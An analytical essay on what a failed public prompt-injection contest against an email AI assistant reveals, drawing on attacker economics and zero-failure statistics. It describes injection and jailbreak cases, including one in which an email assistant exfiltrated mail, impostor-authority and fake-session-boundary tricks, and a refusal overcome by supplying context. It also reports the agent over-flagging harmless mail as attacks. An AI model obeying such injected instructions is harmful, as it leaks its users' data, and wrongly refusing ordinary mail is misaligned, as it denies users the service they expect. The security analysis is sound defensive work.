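# What failed public attack attempts say about the strongest attackers

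## The problem, and an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts

Organisations often test a system's security by offering the public a prize for breaking it. A successful attack reveals a hole, but failed attacks are harder to interpret because they depend on who tried as well as on the system. The owner usually worries about other attackers, such as a professional thief or a well-funded group whose software can attack all night. When the owner uses the failed attempts to judge how those attackers would do, it is easy to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

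A contest in February 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an AI assistant with its own email address and invited anyone to make it leak a secret file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, but the assistant never leaked the file (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*).

### The contest

The assistant, named Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model handle a person's email, files and other tools. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, then the most capable from the AI company Anthropic. Fiu could open a file called secrets.env, the kind of file where programmers keep passwords and access keys. About fifteen lines of plain English instructions protected it. Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) reproduces the main ones, which told Fiu never to reveal,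 quote or paraphrase the file, and never to run code, change its own configuration or send data to an outside address because of something in an email.

Nothing in the software enforced these lines. The instructions also told Fiu not to answer an email without its owner's approval, but the software would have let it send a reply anyway. So the contest tested whether the model would keep to its instructions, which is what Irarrázaval wanted to find out.

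The contest tested prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. This works on real products, and *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a case from the month before the contest. When a user asked the email assistant Superhuman AI to summarize recent mail, hidden instructions in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form that the attacker controlled. The company treated the problem as urgent and fixed it.

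A jailbreak is a different kind of attack, in which the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the model is meant to refuse. One contestant came close to needing one. In hentrep's thread *HackMyClaw* (2026) on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the user iLoveOncall described asking Claude to write an attack email. Claude refused because the request sounded unethical, then complied after iLoveOncall pasted in the contest's introduction. The introduction was true, so this was perhaps ordinary persuasion, but a false introduction might have worked as well.

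About two hours after the link appeared on Hacker News, Irarrázaval had counted 400 emails, none of them successful. After three days there were 4,000 from 1,600 senders, and the final figures in the June account are over 6,000 emails from over 2,000 senders. People posed as Fiu's future self, compliance auditors with a 24-hour deadline, colleagues in the middle of an emergency, and an "OpenClaw Admin" with an address at a public mail service. Several tried French, Spanish or Italian. According to the February account, the crude attacks failed at once, while fake support tickets and impersonated authorities "got closer", but Irarrázaval does not explain how close they got or how he measured it.

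Accounts of the prize differ because it grew. It was $100 when the thread began, and the February account mentions only one sponsor, Corgea. By 26 February, HackMyClaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026), the contest's own page, listed a prize of $1,000: $100 from Irarrázaval, $200 from Corgea, $200 from an anonymous donor and $500 from Abnormal AI. It also listed $500 in credits for running the model. Roughly two thirds of the emails had arrived by 20 February, before Abnormal AI doubled the prize, so most attempts were made for a prize of at most $500.

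### What the emails met

An attempt is one input sent to a system in order to break it, and a campaign is all of one attacker's attempts against one target. By the final figures, Fiu faced about 2,000 campaigns, averaging about three attempts each. This counts each sender address as one attacker, but one person can use several addresses, so the real campaigns may have been fewer and longer. The number of attempts also varied, with one person sending 20 versions of an attack in four minutes and another sending a single email and calling it a best shot.

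Few of these people could learn anything from failing, because unsuccessful emails normally got no answer. Irarrázaval once had Fiu send a snarky reply to the latest 50 attackers, but stopped because every reply cost money. Fiu also checked its inbox only every hour, later every three hours. Attackers had almost no way to tell whether a fake audit worked better than a fake emergency. Irarrázaval thinks 20 emails back and forth with the agent would be more dangerous than 20 sent without any replies, and would have had Fiu answer everything if credits had been unlimited.

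The agent's behaviour also changed during the contest. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails, saying they looked like more prompt injection, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the five-hundredth email, it wrote in its memory file that "The volume suggests this is a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity." Some senders had helped it reach that conclusion by congratulating it on reaching the top of Hacker News.

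Reading emails in batches caused a further problem. When the first few emails in a batch were obvious attacks, Fiu treated the rest with more suspicion. Irarrázaval later changed the setup so that the model read each email in a fresh context, without the others in view. This was an improvement, but Irarrázaval doesn't say when it happened or how many emails came before and after it. The 6,000 attempts therefore mix at least two experiments in unknown proportions, and they include some emails that the agent hardly read and some that were friendly greetings.

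### Two readings, and the objections

Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier and came away less worried about it. The June account gives most of the credit to the model, which Anthropic had trained to resist such attacks, and adds that smaller models would probably do worse. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, commented on the post of the same name in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*. Willison (2026) also wrote that AI companies' work on this training seems to make the attacks much harder, but warned that 6,000 failures guarantee nothing against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and that nobody should deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Irarrázaval would not trust an agent with arbitrary permissions either.

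The two largely agree, and their shared view is plausible. But the contest by itself gives only weak support to the part about training, because it ran one model and had nothing to compare it with. The best comparison in hentrep's thread is an anecdote from the user InsideOutSanta, who ran OpenClaw on a different model, Kimi K2.5, and let friends talk to it. InsideOutSanta found that it gave away secrets even unprompted because it confused one person with another.

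Other people in the thread doubted that the contest had measured the model's resistance at all. In the contest's first hours, jimrandomh predicted that the defender would win for the wrong reason, because a subtle request for the file is much easier to spot among twenty clumsy ones. Irarrázaval agreed that this affected the exercise, and the later switch to fresh contexts answers the objection for the emails that came after it. It is unclear whether the switch also removed the note about a security exercise from the agent's memory. A real attacker's email would normally arrive among invoices and newsletters, with no such note in memory.

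The user kevincloudsec pointed out that email is a narrow channel when the attacker can't see a response and adjust. Irarrázaval had a fair answer to a similar complaint: most people who run such an assistant will also tell it not to reply without approval, so the silence is realistic. The contest's results may therefore apply quite well to assistants set up that way, but rather poorly to an assistant that chats with strangers.

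RIMR raised a different worry, that the contest offered no proof Fiu could still do its job. Anyone can write instructions that make an agent so obstinate that it never leaks anything, but such an agent would be useless. Another user, tylervigen, found some evidence for this worry in the public log, where messages that would earlier have counted as a friendly hello were now logged as "unknown" or "social engineering".

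One commenter, veganmosfet, reported a successful prompt injection against OpenClaw with the same model, Opus 4.6, in a different setup. In that setup, OpenClaw passed the untrusted email to the model in the channel meant for the user's own messages, which can confuse the model about whose instructions it is reading. The report is weak evidence because it is only a few sentences from one person and doesn't include the attack. But if the report is correct, one person succeeded against the same program and model that 2,000 people failed to break in the other setup.

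That also shows why a success rate needs a stated denominator. "Attack success rate" sometimes means the share of attempts that succeed, which here is zero out of 6,000, and sometimes the share of scenarios that are broken, which here is zero out of one. The user iLoveOncall had the second figure in mind when objecting that a single target, attacked through a single channel, covers little of the range of situations an assistant faces in use.

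### Who the contest was about

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources the attacker has. The rules on HackMyClaw's page amount to one. The attacker wants the contents of secrets.env, and knows which model and program are running and that the defence is ten or twenty lines of instructions. Email is the only way in, and attacks on the server itself are forbidden. Contestants can send several emails if they are reasonable about it, but anyone who automates the sending risks a ban.

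Most participants were casual attackers, people who try briefly, for fun or a small prize, with little knowledge of the defence. One had ChatGPT write a country song about a secret lover and worked the file name into it. Another, scottmf, dictated an email that politely accepted all responsibility for the consequences of receiving the file, but thought it unlikely to work. scottmf also wrote a long attack that tried to break out of the batch of emails by imitating the boundaries between them, which is closer to a serious attempt. A determined attacker has skill, time, money and a reason to keep trying against one target. Some of the 2,000 participants may have had the skill, but the contest gave them little reason to persist.

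The worst-case attacker is the strongest one the threat model allows. Here that means whoever could write the most effective email within the rules. This person may not have taken part, or may not exist yet.

Given these distinctions, "nobody broke it" suggests answers to three separate questions, and the evidence is much more relevant to some of them than to others.

If the 2,000 people had each sent 100 emails instead of three, their success would have depended partly on luck and partly on what they learned along the way. Luck matters because a language model's output varies from run to run, so an email that fails today might work tomorrow. One user described a telephone bot that was instructed to hang up only at the end of a call but occasionally hung up in the middle. Standard statistics can turn the 6,000 failures into an upper limit on how often further emails of the same kind would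 succeed. The contest provides almost no evidence about learning, because its attackers received so little feedback.

One success is enough to lose the secret, so the skill of the average participant hardly matters. A hundred times as many contestants would probably include somebody better than the current best, whereas a hundred more attempts from each existing contestant would not. The user mpeg claimed to have won an earlier contest of this type, with thousands of players and a large prize, by inserting text that looked like the start of a new user's session, so that the model took what came before as belonging to someone else. The models then were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and the trick may well be useless now. Still, the result of a contest like that depends on whether one particular person takes part. To infer anything about 200,000 people from 2,000, we need some idea of how skill varies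 among them and how far the top of the range extends.

More contestants of the same sort would not show what a different kind of attacker could do. Irarrázaval had published the agent's configuration by 20 February, so a determined attacker could have built a private copy of Fiu, tried thousands of emails on it, revised them after each failure (an adaptive attack), and sent the real Fiu only the one that worked. The contest would have counted that whole campaign as a single attempt. The reward could also be far above $1,000. datsci_est_2015 argued in the thread that an attacker who puts a first-rate injection on a web page could collect secrets from every AI agent that visits it, which spreads the cost of developing the attack over many victims.

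Automated attackers differ even more from the people who wrote to Fiu. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) reports that investigators of an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 actions by AI agents over four and a half days. These were steps in a break-in, not injection emails, so the number isn't comparable to Irarrázaval's 6,000, but the agents' persistence is relevant to both kinds of attack. A person who has failed three times tends to give up, while an agent can drop a failed approach and start on the next with almost no effort. The contest's rules discouraged sending emails this way, and its 6,000 failures mostly came from people who stopped early.

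## Decide which attacker the claim is about

Most people who wrote to Fiu stopped after a few emails, which was sensible given a prize of at most $1,000. A real attacker might go on for much longer, or never start, depending on what the secret is worth and how much effort and money it takes to keep trying. Security economists study these choices, and their work helps us decide which attackers a failed contest is evidence about.

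### When an attack is worth the effort

Someone who attacks for money should go ahead if the chance of success times the gain exceeds the cost:

*p* × *G* > *C*

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking a system and values an hour of work at $100. A $1,000 prize is then worth $50 on average, which pays for half an hour. If the system guards something worth $1,000,000 to the attacker, the same 5% chance is worth $50,000 and pays for 500 hours.

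Few contestants could have had even a 5% chance of success. At that rate, about 100 of the 2,000 would have succeeded, but none did. For most of them, their chances didn't justify even half an hour's work, so they presumably wrote for fun and had little reason to send a fortieth email.

The fixed 5% is a simplification, because the chance of success normally grows with the work. For an attacker who has already started, at $100 an hour, another hour is worth spending if it raises the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points for the $1,000 prize, or a hundredth of a percentage point for the $1,000,000 target. An attacker pursuing the larger sum can therefore sensibly keep going through weeks of failure.

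The gain and the cost are easy to get wrong. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, points out in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password still needs a "money mule", who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used only once or twice. A secret's value to its owner can also be a poor guide to what a thief would get for it.

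The gain can also come from more than one victim. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, consider a thief who finds an unreported flaw in a product that many organisations use. The thief robs them one after another until somebody detects the method and the manufacturer repairs the flaw. Suppose each theft succeeds with probability *q* and yields loot *L*, carries a probability *c* of a punishment worth *F*, and exposes the flaw with probability *d*. The thief can expect 1/*d* thefts before losing the flaw, so it is worth

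(*qL* − *cF*) / *d*

For example, suppose half the thefts succeed, the loot is $10,000, there is a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty, and each theft has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw. One theft is worth $4,000, but the flaw is worth $40,000 because it lasts for ten thefts on average. An organisation would be wrong to feel safe because breaking in would cost a thief $10,000. Doubling the chance of exposure would halve the flaw's value.

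This matters for Fiu because other people also run OpenClaw with Claude, and a thief with a working injection would consider the combined value of what all their assistants hold.

### Mass attackers and targeted attackers

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) starts from the puzzle that most people neglect computer security yet come to no harm. In one survey the paper cites, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, but estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users lose control of an account each year.

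There are too few attackers for every internet user to face one who tries everything against them alone. Herley calculates that, with about two billion people online at the time, even two million attackers would have had a thousand users each to get through. Security experts still often picture one attacker focused on one defender, which makes the defender only as safe as their weakest point.

Florêncio and Herley instead model an attacker who launches the same attack on *N* users and expects to earn

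(1 − *s*) × (*p*₁*G*₁ + *p*₂*G*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*G*ₙ) − *C*(*N*)

where *n* = *N*. Here *p*₁ is the chance that the first user falls for the attack, *G*₁ is what the attacker gains from that user, and so on. *C*(*N*) is the cost of reaching everybody, and *s* is the chance that a bank or another provider stops the fraud. Because the attacker needs the whole sum to exceed the cost, careful users protect careless ones. If enough people resist an attack, it loses money, the attacker drops it, and those who would have fallen for it escape as well.

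Their best example is the person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Assume that 1% of people do this, and that an attacker can automatically find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker can then get into one account in a million. If that account holds $100, the attacker earns $100 for every million people tried. If 100 attackers have the same idea, they earn an average of $1 each, which is less than it costs to research a million people's dogs.

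Mass attacks are viable when extra victims cost almost nothing. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a news report on a talk by Herley, gives the example of phishing, where sending 10 million emails costs hardly more than sending five million once the equipment is in place. An attacker who spends time on each victim lacks this advantage and needs victims worth more than average. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argues that targeting individuals works only if value is concentrated in a few people and the attacker can see who they are.

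It is hard for an attacker to tell who is worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 is, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. By Herley's calculation, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among the profitable victims as among everyone else. Many people with something worth stealing escape attack because they look like everyone else.

All of this concerns attackers who want money. Florêncio and Herley say that their model leaves out revenge, curiosity, the wish for fame, and organised groups that pursue one target for a long time. One of Herley's own cases shows why these omissions matter. Attackers spent several hours getting into the accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at the magazine *Wired*, and wiped several devices. Herley argues, probably rightly, that they would have struggled to make money from this, but they still harmed Honan.

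The typical attacker matters most when a system has many users, attracts mostly low-effort attacks, and loses a little each time one succeeds. If a shop's chatbot sometimes grants a $20 refund that it shouldn't, the shop's losses depend on how often customers manage this, which a public test with ordinary people roughly measures. But if an assistant can read the password to a firm's bank account, one success could be ruinous, and the reward would justify months of work. The firm should worry about the best attacker who would find it worthwhile to try, however many others fail.

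### Attackers who reuse what works

Capable attackers often do less than they could. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) reports that attacks on the web concentrated on about 100 of the about 50,000 vulnerabilities then listed in databases. Its explanation is that writing a new exploit, a working method for using a vulnerability, takes skilled work, whereas running an old one takes almost none.

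In their model, owners repair their machines at a steady rate *λ*. If there are *N* machines and a share *θ* of them is vulnerable at the start, then after time *t* the attacker can still reach

*N*(*t*) = *N* × *θ* × *e*^(−*λt*)

machines. They cite research in which patching 90% of vulnerable machines could take over six months. If it took exactly six months and followed this curve, half the machines would still be open after nearly two months. The attacker goes on earning from the shrinking pool, and writes a new exploit only when the extra income covers the cost. A second exploit for the same version of the same software opens almost no new machines, so the attacker shouldn't bother with one.

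To test this, Allodi and colleagues used records from the security company Symantec, covering over a million computers for up to three years each. They compared successive attacks on similar machines. If attackers avoid work, the second attack should usually use the same vulnerability as the first, and hardly ever a different one in the same software version.

Repeats of the same vulnerability were the most common in all four categories of software. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Internet Explorer's apparent exception to the rule about second exploits came entirely from one pair of vulnerabilities. The code for one exploit was mostly a rearranged copy of the code for the other, which fits the theory fairly well because copying an exploit takes very little work. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier study of Symantec's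 data, found that attackers kept an exploit for two years before replacing it.

The records are better evidence of the pattern than of the motive. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people able to write exploits could produce the same pattern, though they think this less likely because many sellers compete in underground markets. Their statistical model also explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines an attack hits. Symantec's software could record only the attacks it recognised, so an exploit good enough to escape notice would be missing from the data. Such records also mostly describe untargeted attacks, as Allodi (2018) notes of field data in general.

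If attackers on AI assistants behave similarly, most will start with tricks that have worked elsewhere. Many of Fiu's contestants did something like this with their fake audits and emergencies, so their failure is decent evidence about attackers who reuse old tricks. But the Symantec data date from 2013 or earlier, and the argument assumes new exploits are expensive to develop. If AI makes them cheap, attackers have less reason to reuse old ones.

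### What a break costs

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its cost to break, which is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. That cost depends on the most efficient attacker, so thousands of inefficient ones don't change it. If nobody can break a system for less than $1,000, it can protect $100 from a thief who wants a profit, unless the thief can use the same method ten times or more.

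The decision rule is consistent with this measure. Half an hour of work at $100 an hour costs $50. With a 5% chance of success, the expected cost is $1,000 per success, so a $1,000 prize only just covers it.

Schechter proposed using rewards to find the cost to break a system. If a company buys a working exploit for $5,000, the cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the exploit at that price. If the company then offers $5,000 for every new vulnerability, repairs each one, and eventually gets no more reports, the cost to break should be at least $5,000, because anyone who could find another vulnerability for less would have collected the reward. RSA, a security company, offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its encryption system, and Schechter suggests that the reassurance from these rewards may have helped the system become an industry standard.

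Both bounds can fail. A researcher who reports a flaw to the manufacturer for $5,000 might refuse to sell it to a criminal at any price, so a criminal might have to pay more than $5,000. The lower bound needs stronger assumptions, namely that the people who could do the job cheaply know about the reward, can claim it, and prefer it to what a criminal would pay.

If 100 people in the world could each break a system for less than the reward, and each independently had a 1% chance of hearing about it and taking part, the chance that none of them would take part is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. In that case, the reward would go unclaimed despite their ability to earn it.

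The $1,000 prize for Fiu's secrets is therefore a weak lower bound, especially since the prize was smaller when most of the emails arrived and the rules discouraged automated sending. Even a professional certain of success would have earned only ten hours' pay at $100 an hour, which is little reason to interrupt other work.

Some companies offer far more. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an unsigned analysis of the market, reports that in 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million for a full chain, which is several exploits joined into one complete attack. At a 5% chance of success and $100 an hour, that would pay for 1,000 hours of work. An unclaimed reward of this kind is probably more informative than an unclaimed contest prize, since people who find vulnerabilities for a living have reason to know about it. But the reward sets an upper bound on the cost of an attack only after Apple has paid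 somebody.

A contest organiser could learn more by raising the reward gradually until someone claims it, as Schechter also suggests. The person who can break the system most cheaply can't wait for the highest reward, because the person with the next lowest cost might claim it first. The reward paid is then an estimate of the cost to break the system, whereas an unclaimed fixed prize sets no upper limit on that cost.

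### How long a break takes

Researchers have also tried to measure an attacker's effort by the time spent. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from experiments in which people tried to break into computer systems. In the experiment it describes, the attackers were undergraduates.

Jonsson and Olovsson suggest that an attacker goes through three phases. In the learning phase, successes are rare because the attacker doesn't yet know the system. They become much more frequent in the standard phase, when the attacker applies known methods. In the innovative phase, the attacker has to invent new methods, and successes become rare again.

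During the standard phase, the times between successes followed an exponential distribution. This happens if a success is equally likely in every hour, however long the attacker has already waited. If the average wait is *m* hours, the chance of at least one success within *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*). With an average of four hours, an attacker has a 22% chance of succeeding in the first hour and an 86% chance within eight.

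If prompt injection follows a similar course, people who sent Fiu three emails and got no reply probably never left the learning phase. Their failures would be a poor guide to what they could have done with a week of practice. This is a guess, because the experiments involved students and 1990s computer systems. The steady rate also applies only to known methods, which an attacker may soon exhaust against a well-defended system.

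McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, went further and gave separate estimates for four levels of skill. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory and wanted to know how much a set of repairs had improved an industrial control system. In their model, an attacker who has an exploit ready needs one working day on average. An attacker without one must find or write an exploit for a known vulnerability, at 5.8 days per try, and if that fails must wait for a new vulnerability to appear. The chance of having an exploit ready is

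*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*vm*/*k*)

where *v* is the number of known vulnerabilities in the component under attack, *m* is the number of exploits the attacker has (so it no longer means a waiting time), and *k* is the total number of known vulnerabilities, 9,447 at the time. The last two columns below apply their formulas to a component with 20 known vulnerabilities and to an attacker who has to wait for a new one.

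| Skill level | Exploits at hand | Share of vulnerabilities the attacker can use | Chance of having an exploit ready | Expected wait for a new vulnerability and exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 10% | 193 days |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 27% | 92 days |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 41% | 46 days |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 61% | 21 days |

Most of these large differences come from assumptions McQueen and colleagues made. They took the novice's 50 exploits from a public website and assumed the larger numbers. The shares in the third column rest on one expert's judgement of 20 vulnerabilities. They admit they chose the working day "somewhat arbitrarily", and they had not validated some of their other assumptions. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* (Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski, 2018) later treated skill as a continuous quantity,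 which avoids the four arbitrary skill levels but still requires someone to measure skill.

The repairs removed 86% of the control system's vulnerabilities, but only 42% of those in the component on the attacker's easiest route. By the model's estimate, breaking that component took only 13% to 30% longer than before, depending on the attacker's skill. Counting the remaining vulnerabilities can therefore overstate a system's security, and so can counting failed attacks if they all took a harder route.

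### Six choices to make before reading the result

Schechter and Smith observe that deciding how much security is enough requires assumptions about who the attackers are, what they want and what resources they have. For an AI assistant, it helps to split these assumptions into six choices. The table compares Irarrázaval's contest with one plausible determined attacker.

| Choice | The contest | A determined attacker |
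|---|---|---|
| Access | Email only | Email, and perhaps web pages or documents that the assistant reads |
| Knowledge of the defence | The model, the program and, by 20 February, the configuration | The same, if the owner publishes it or somebody leaks it |
| Feedback | Almost none | Full, from a private copy of the assistant |
| Number of attempts | About three per sender | Thousands on the copy, perhaps one on the real assistant |
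| Budget | Some spare time | Up to the chance of success times the gain |
| Goal | The contents of one file | Anything useful, such as a payment or a forwarded email |

The choices affect one another. An attacker with money can run a private copy of the assistant and get feedback from it, which makes each further attempt more valuable. A limit on emails to the real assistant does little to stop an attacker who can practise on a copy. The owner should make these choices before seeing the result, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever attacker has just failed.

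If only casual attackers would bother with a system, their failed attempts are nearly the right evidence of its security. For example, a museum chatbot that answers questions about opening hours holds no secrets and can't spend money, and the worst likely outcome of an attack is an embarrassing screenshot. If 2,000 people try to make it say something rude and fail, the museum has tested it against people much like those who will use it, provided the attackers could see its answers.

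A private person's email assistant is harder to judge. It may hold nothing worth a determined attacker's effort, so a contest like Irarrázaval's covers much of the risk. But if thousands of people run the same program on the same model, an attacker can develop one injection and send it to all of them. That can justify effort that no single inbox would, so failed attempts by hobbyists are much weaker evidence about this attacker.

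## Count the evidence and bound the success rate

After deciding which attacker to worry about, an owner has to estimate a success rate from the log of failures. Fiu's log has no successes in 6,000 emails, but the true success rate needn't be zero. If one email in 10,000 worked, a contest of this size would still end without a leak more than half the time. Once we decide what to count, simple statistics can put an upper limit on the rate.

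### What counts as one attempt

We could count the attempts in Fiu's log by email, by person (here the same as by campaign) or by distinct idea. The best unit depends on what we want to predict and on which observations are independent, meaning that knowing one result doesn't help us predict another. Someone who sends the same fake audit 20 times with different greetings has sent 20 emails but has probably tested only one idea.

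A success rate can change more than tenfold depending on which attempts are counted. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which over 2,800 people tried to make language models print "I have been PWNED" or reveal a secret key. The contest had ten challenges and three models, including the one then behind ChatGPT. Contestants could try as many prompts as they liked in an online playground, then submit their best prompt for each challenge. In the playground, 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 submitted prompts.

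The playground figure covers the search itself, including repeated inputs and random words that people typed to test the system. The submission figure covers what people chose to hand in after searching, so it mostly reflects their ability to recognise a prompt that worked. For an owner, the success rate by scenario may matter more. Contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, a rate of 90%. The playground log's entries are anonymous, so nobody can calculate a success rate by person from them.

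The contest's data sheet lists 589,331 playground entries and 58,257 submitted prompts. Other totals differ, perhaps because most of the analysis leaves out the tenth challenge, which nobody solved. The models are outdated, so these rates don't apply to current ones, but any contest with a practice area would show a similar gap between practice and submitted prompts.

A later contest, *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), recorded what happened to each attempt along the way. In it, 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant, which ran on one of two models behind various defences. They made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different prompts. Some of the duplicates were probably the same email sent against a different defence, which is a fair test of another system, so it makes sense to remove duplicates separately for each system.

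An exact copy sent to the same system can also be useful. Schulhoff and colleagues found at least 6,000 prompts in their data that work only some of the time. Resending one of these gives it another chance to succeed, though it doesn't test a new idea.

Next, we discard attempts that never reached the part of the system we are asking about. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, there were about 371,000 submissions, and the assistant retrieved the attacker's email in 362,000 of them. The other 9,000 failed against the whole system but provide no evidence about the model. Detectors flagged 183,000 of the retrieved emails. Only about 3,000 submissions, or 0.8% of the total, got past the detectors and made the assistant send exactly the forbidden email. The organisers also recorded what the model did with the flagged emails, and another 21,400 of those would have worked. Without the detectors,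 then, the attack would have succeeded with 6.7% of the retrieved emails.

The success rate also changes when it is counted by team instead of by attempt. On the level where the attacker had to extract a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried beat GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, when a text classifier protected it. With all the defences combined, 17% did. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer this measure for comparing defences because the share of successful submissions depends on how long teams experiment. For example, a team that fails 499 times and then succeeds has a success rate of 0.2% by attempt and 100% by team.

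Distinct ideas are the hardest unit to count, because the number depends on how finely we sort them. One clustering method put the LLMail-Inject prompts into 500 groups, but the analyst chooses that number. Another method found 198 groups and left 92,615 prompts ungrouped. A language model sorted the successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families. Both clustering methods compared the words in the prompts, so they could count an old trick in a new language as a new idea.

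Fiu's log needs similar cleaning to remove greetings and emails that the agent skipped. Google also suspended the contest's account because of the heavy traffic, and *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* reports that getting it back took three days. Any emails that bounced or went unread during that time should come out of the count too.

### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find an upper limit, we look for the success rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

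(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) made this rule known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons to remember it when a report lists no complications, and states it for groups of more than 30 patients. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survived an operation can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

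The 95% in "95% upper limit" describes how often the method works. If the true rate is above the limit, *n* failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what we believed beforehand.

The table applies the rule to Fiu. The 300 ideas are an assumption, because nobody has sorted the emails.

| Unit | Failures | 95% upper limit | What the limit applies to |
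|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 6,000 | 0.05% | The next email |
| Person | 2,000 | 0.15% | The next person's whole campaign |
| Distinct idea | 300 | 1% | The next new idea |

If every email is independent, the limit of 0.05% per email is consistent with the limit of 0.15% per person, since the average person sent three emails. But if one person's emails all succeed or fail together, we have only 2,000 independent observations, and the limit for a single email is also 0.15%. If a third of the emails never got a proper reading, excluding them raises the limit per email from 0.05% to 0.075%.

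Emails that share an idea are probably neither fully independent nor perfect copies of each other. Statisticians handle this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the ones we have. If *n* emails fall into groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between results within a group, a standard approximation is

effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

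With 300 ideas and 20 emails for each, there are 300 independent observations if the correlation is 1 and 6,000 if it is 0. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the number to about 2,070, which raises the limit to roughly 0.15%. We can't estimate the correlation from Fiu's log because every result in it is the same. Reporting the range from 0.05% to 1% is therefore more honest than picking the lowest figure.

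Even 0.05% is less reassuring than it sounds. If that were the true rate, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 further attempts would be

1 − 0.9995^10,000 ≈ 99%

Irarrázaval would have needed about 580,000 independent failures to bring the upper limit low enough that 10,000 further attempts would have at most a 5% chance of at least one success. The true rate may be far below 0.05%, but 6,000 failures aren't enough to establish that.

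The limits also become misleading when we combine them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the combined limit is more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. Suppose three assistants each survive 6,000 independent attempts, which gives each a limit of 0.05%, and an attacker then sends one email to each. Adding the three limits gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the chance of a leak. But if all three assistants really had a rate of 0.05%, the chance of seeing no leak in any of the tests would be only about one in 8,000.

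### Predicting the next attempts

The rule of three gives a plausible upper limit on the success rate. To estimate how likely the next attempts are to fail, we also need a prior, which describes how plausible each rate seemed before the contest. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible.

With this prior, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is the average of (1 − *p*)^*n* over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance that *n* + *k* attempts all fail is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1) for the same reason. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the chance that the next *k* attempts fail, given that the first *n* did:

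(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1)

After 6,000 failures, the next email has a 1 in 6,002 chance of succeeding. The chance that the next 6,000 all fail is 6,001/12,001, or almost exactly 50%. The chance of at least one success in the next 10,000 emails is 62%. This is well below the 99% we got from the upper limit, because the prediction also allows for much lower success rates.

The formula also works for other units. If Fiu really faced 300 independent ideas, there is an even chance that at least one of the next 300 new ideas will work. We need about 19*k* failures to be 95% sure that the next *k* attempts will fail, so we can be fairly confident only about a run of attempts much shorter than the one already seen.

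Even a uniform prior affects the answer. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. With that prior, the chance that 6,000 failures are followed by 6,000 more is about 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such differences between priors are a reason to include what we already know. Suppose earlier contests suggest a success rate of around 1%, and we express this by adding 98 imaginary failures to the uniform prior. This changes almost nothing for the 6,000 emails, but for the 300 ideas it raises the chance that the next 300 fail from 50% to 57%.

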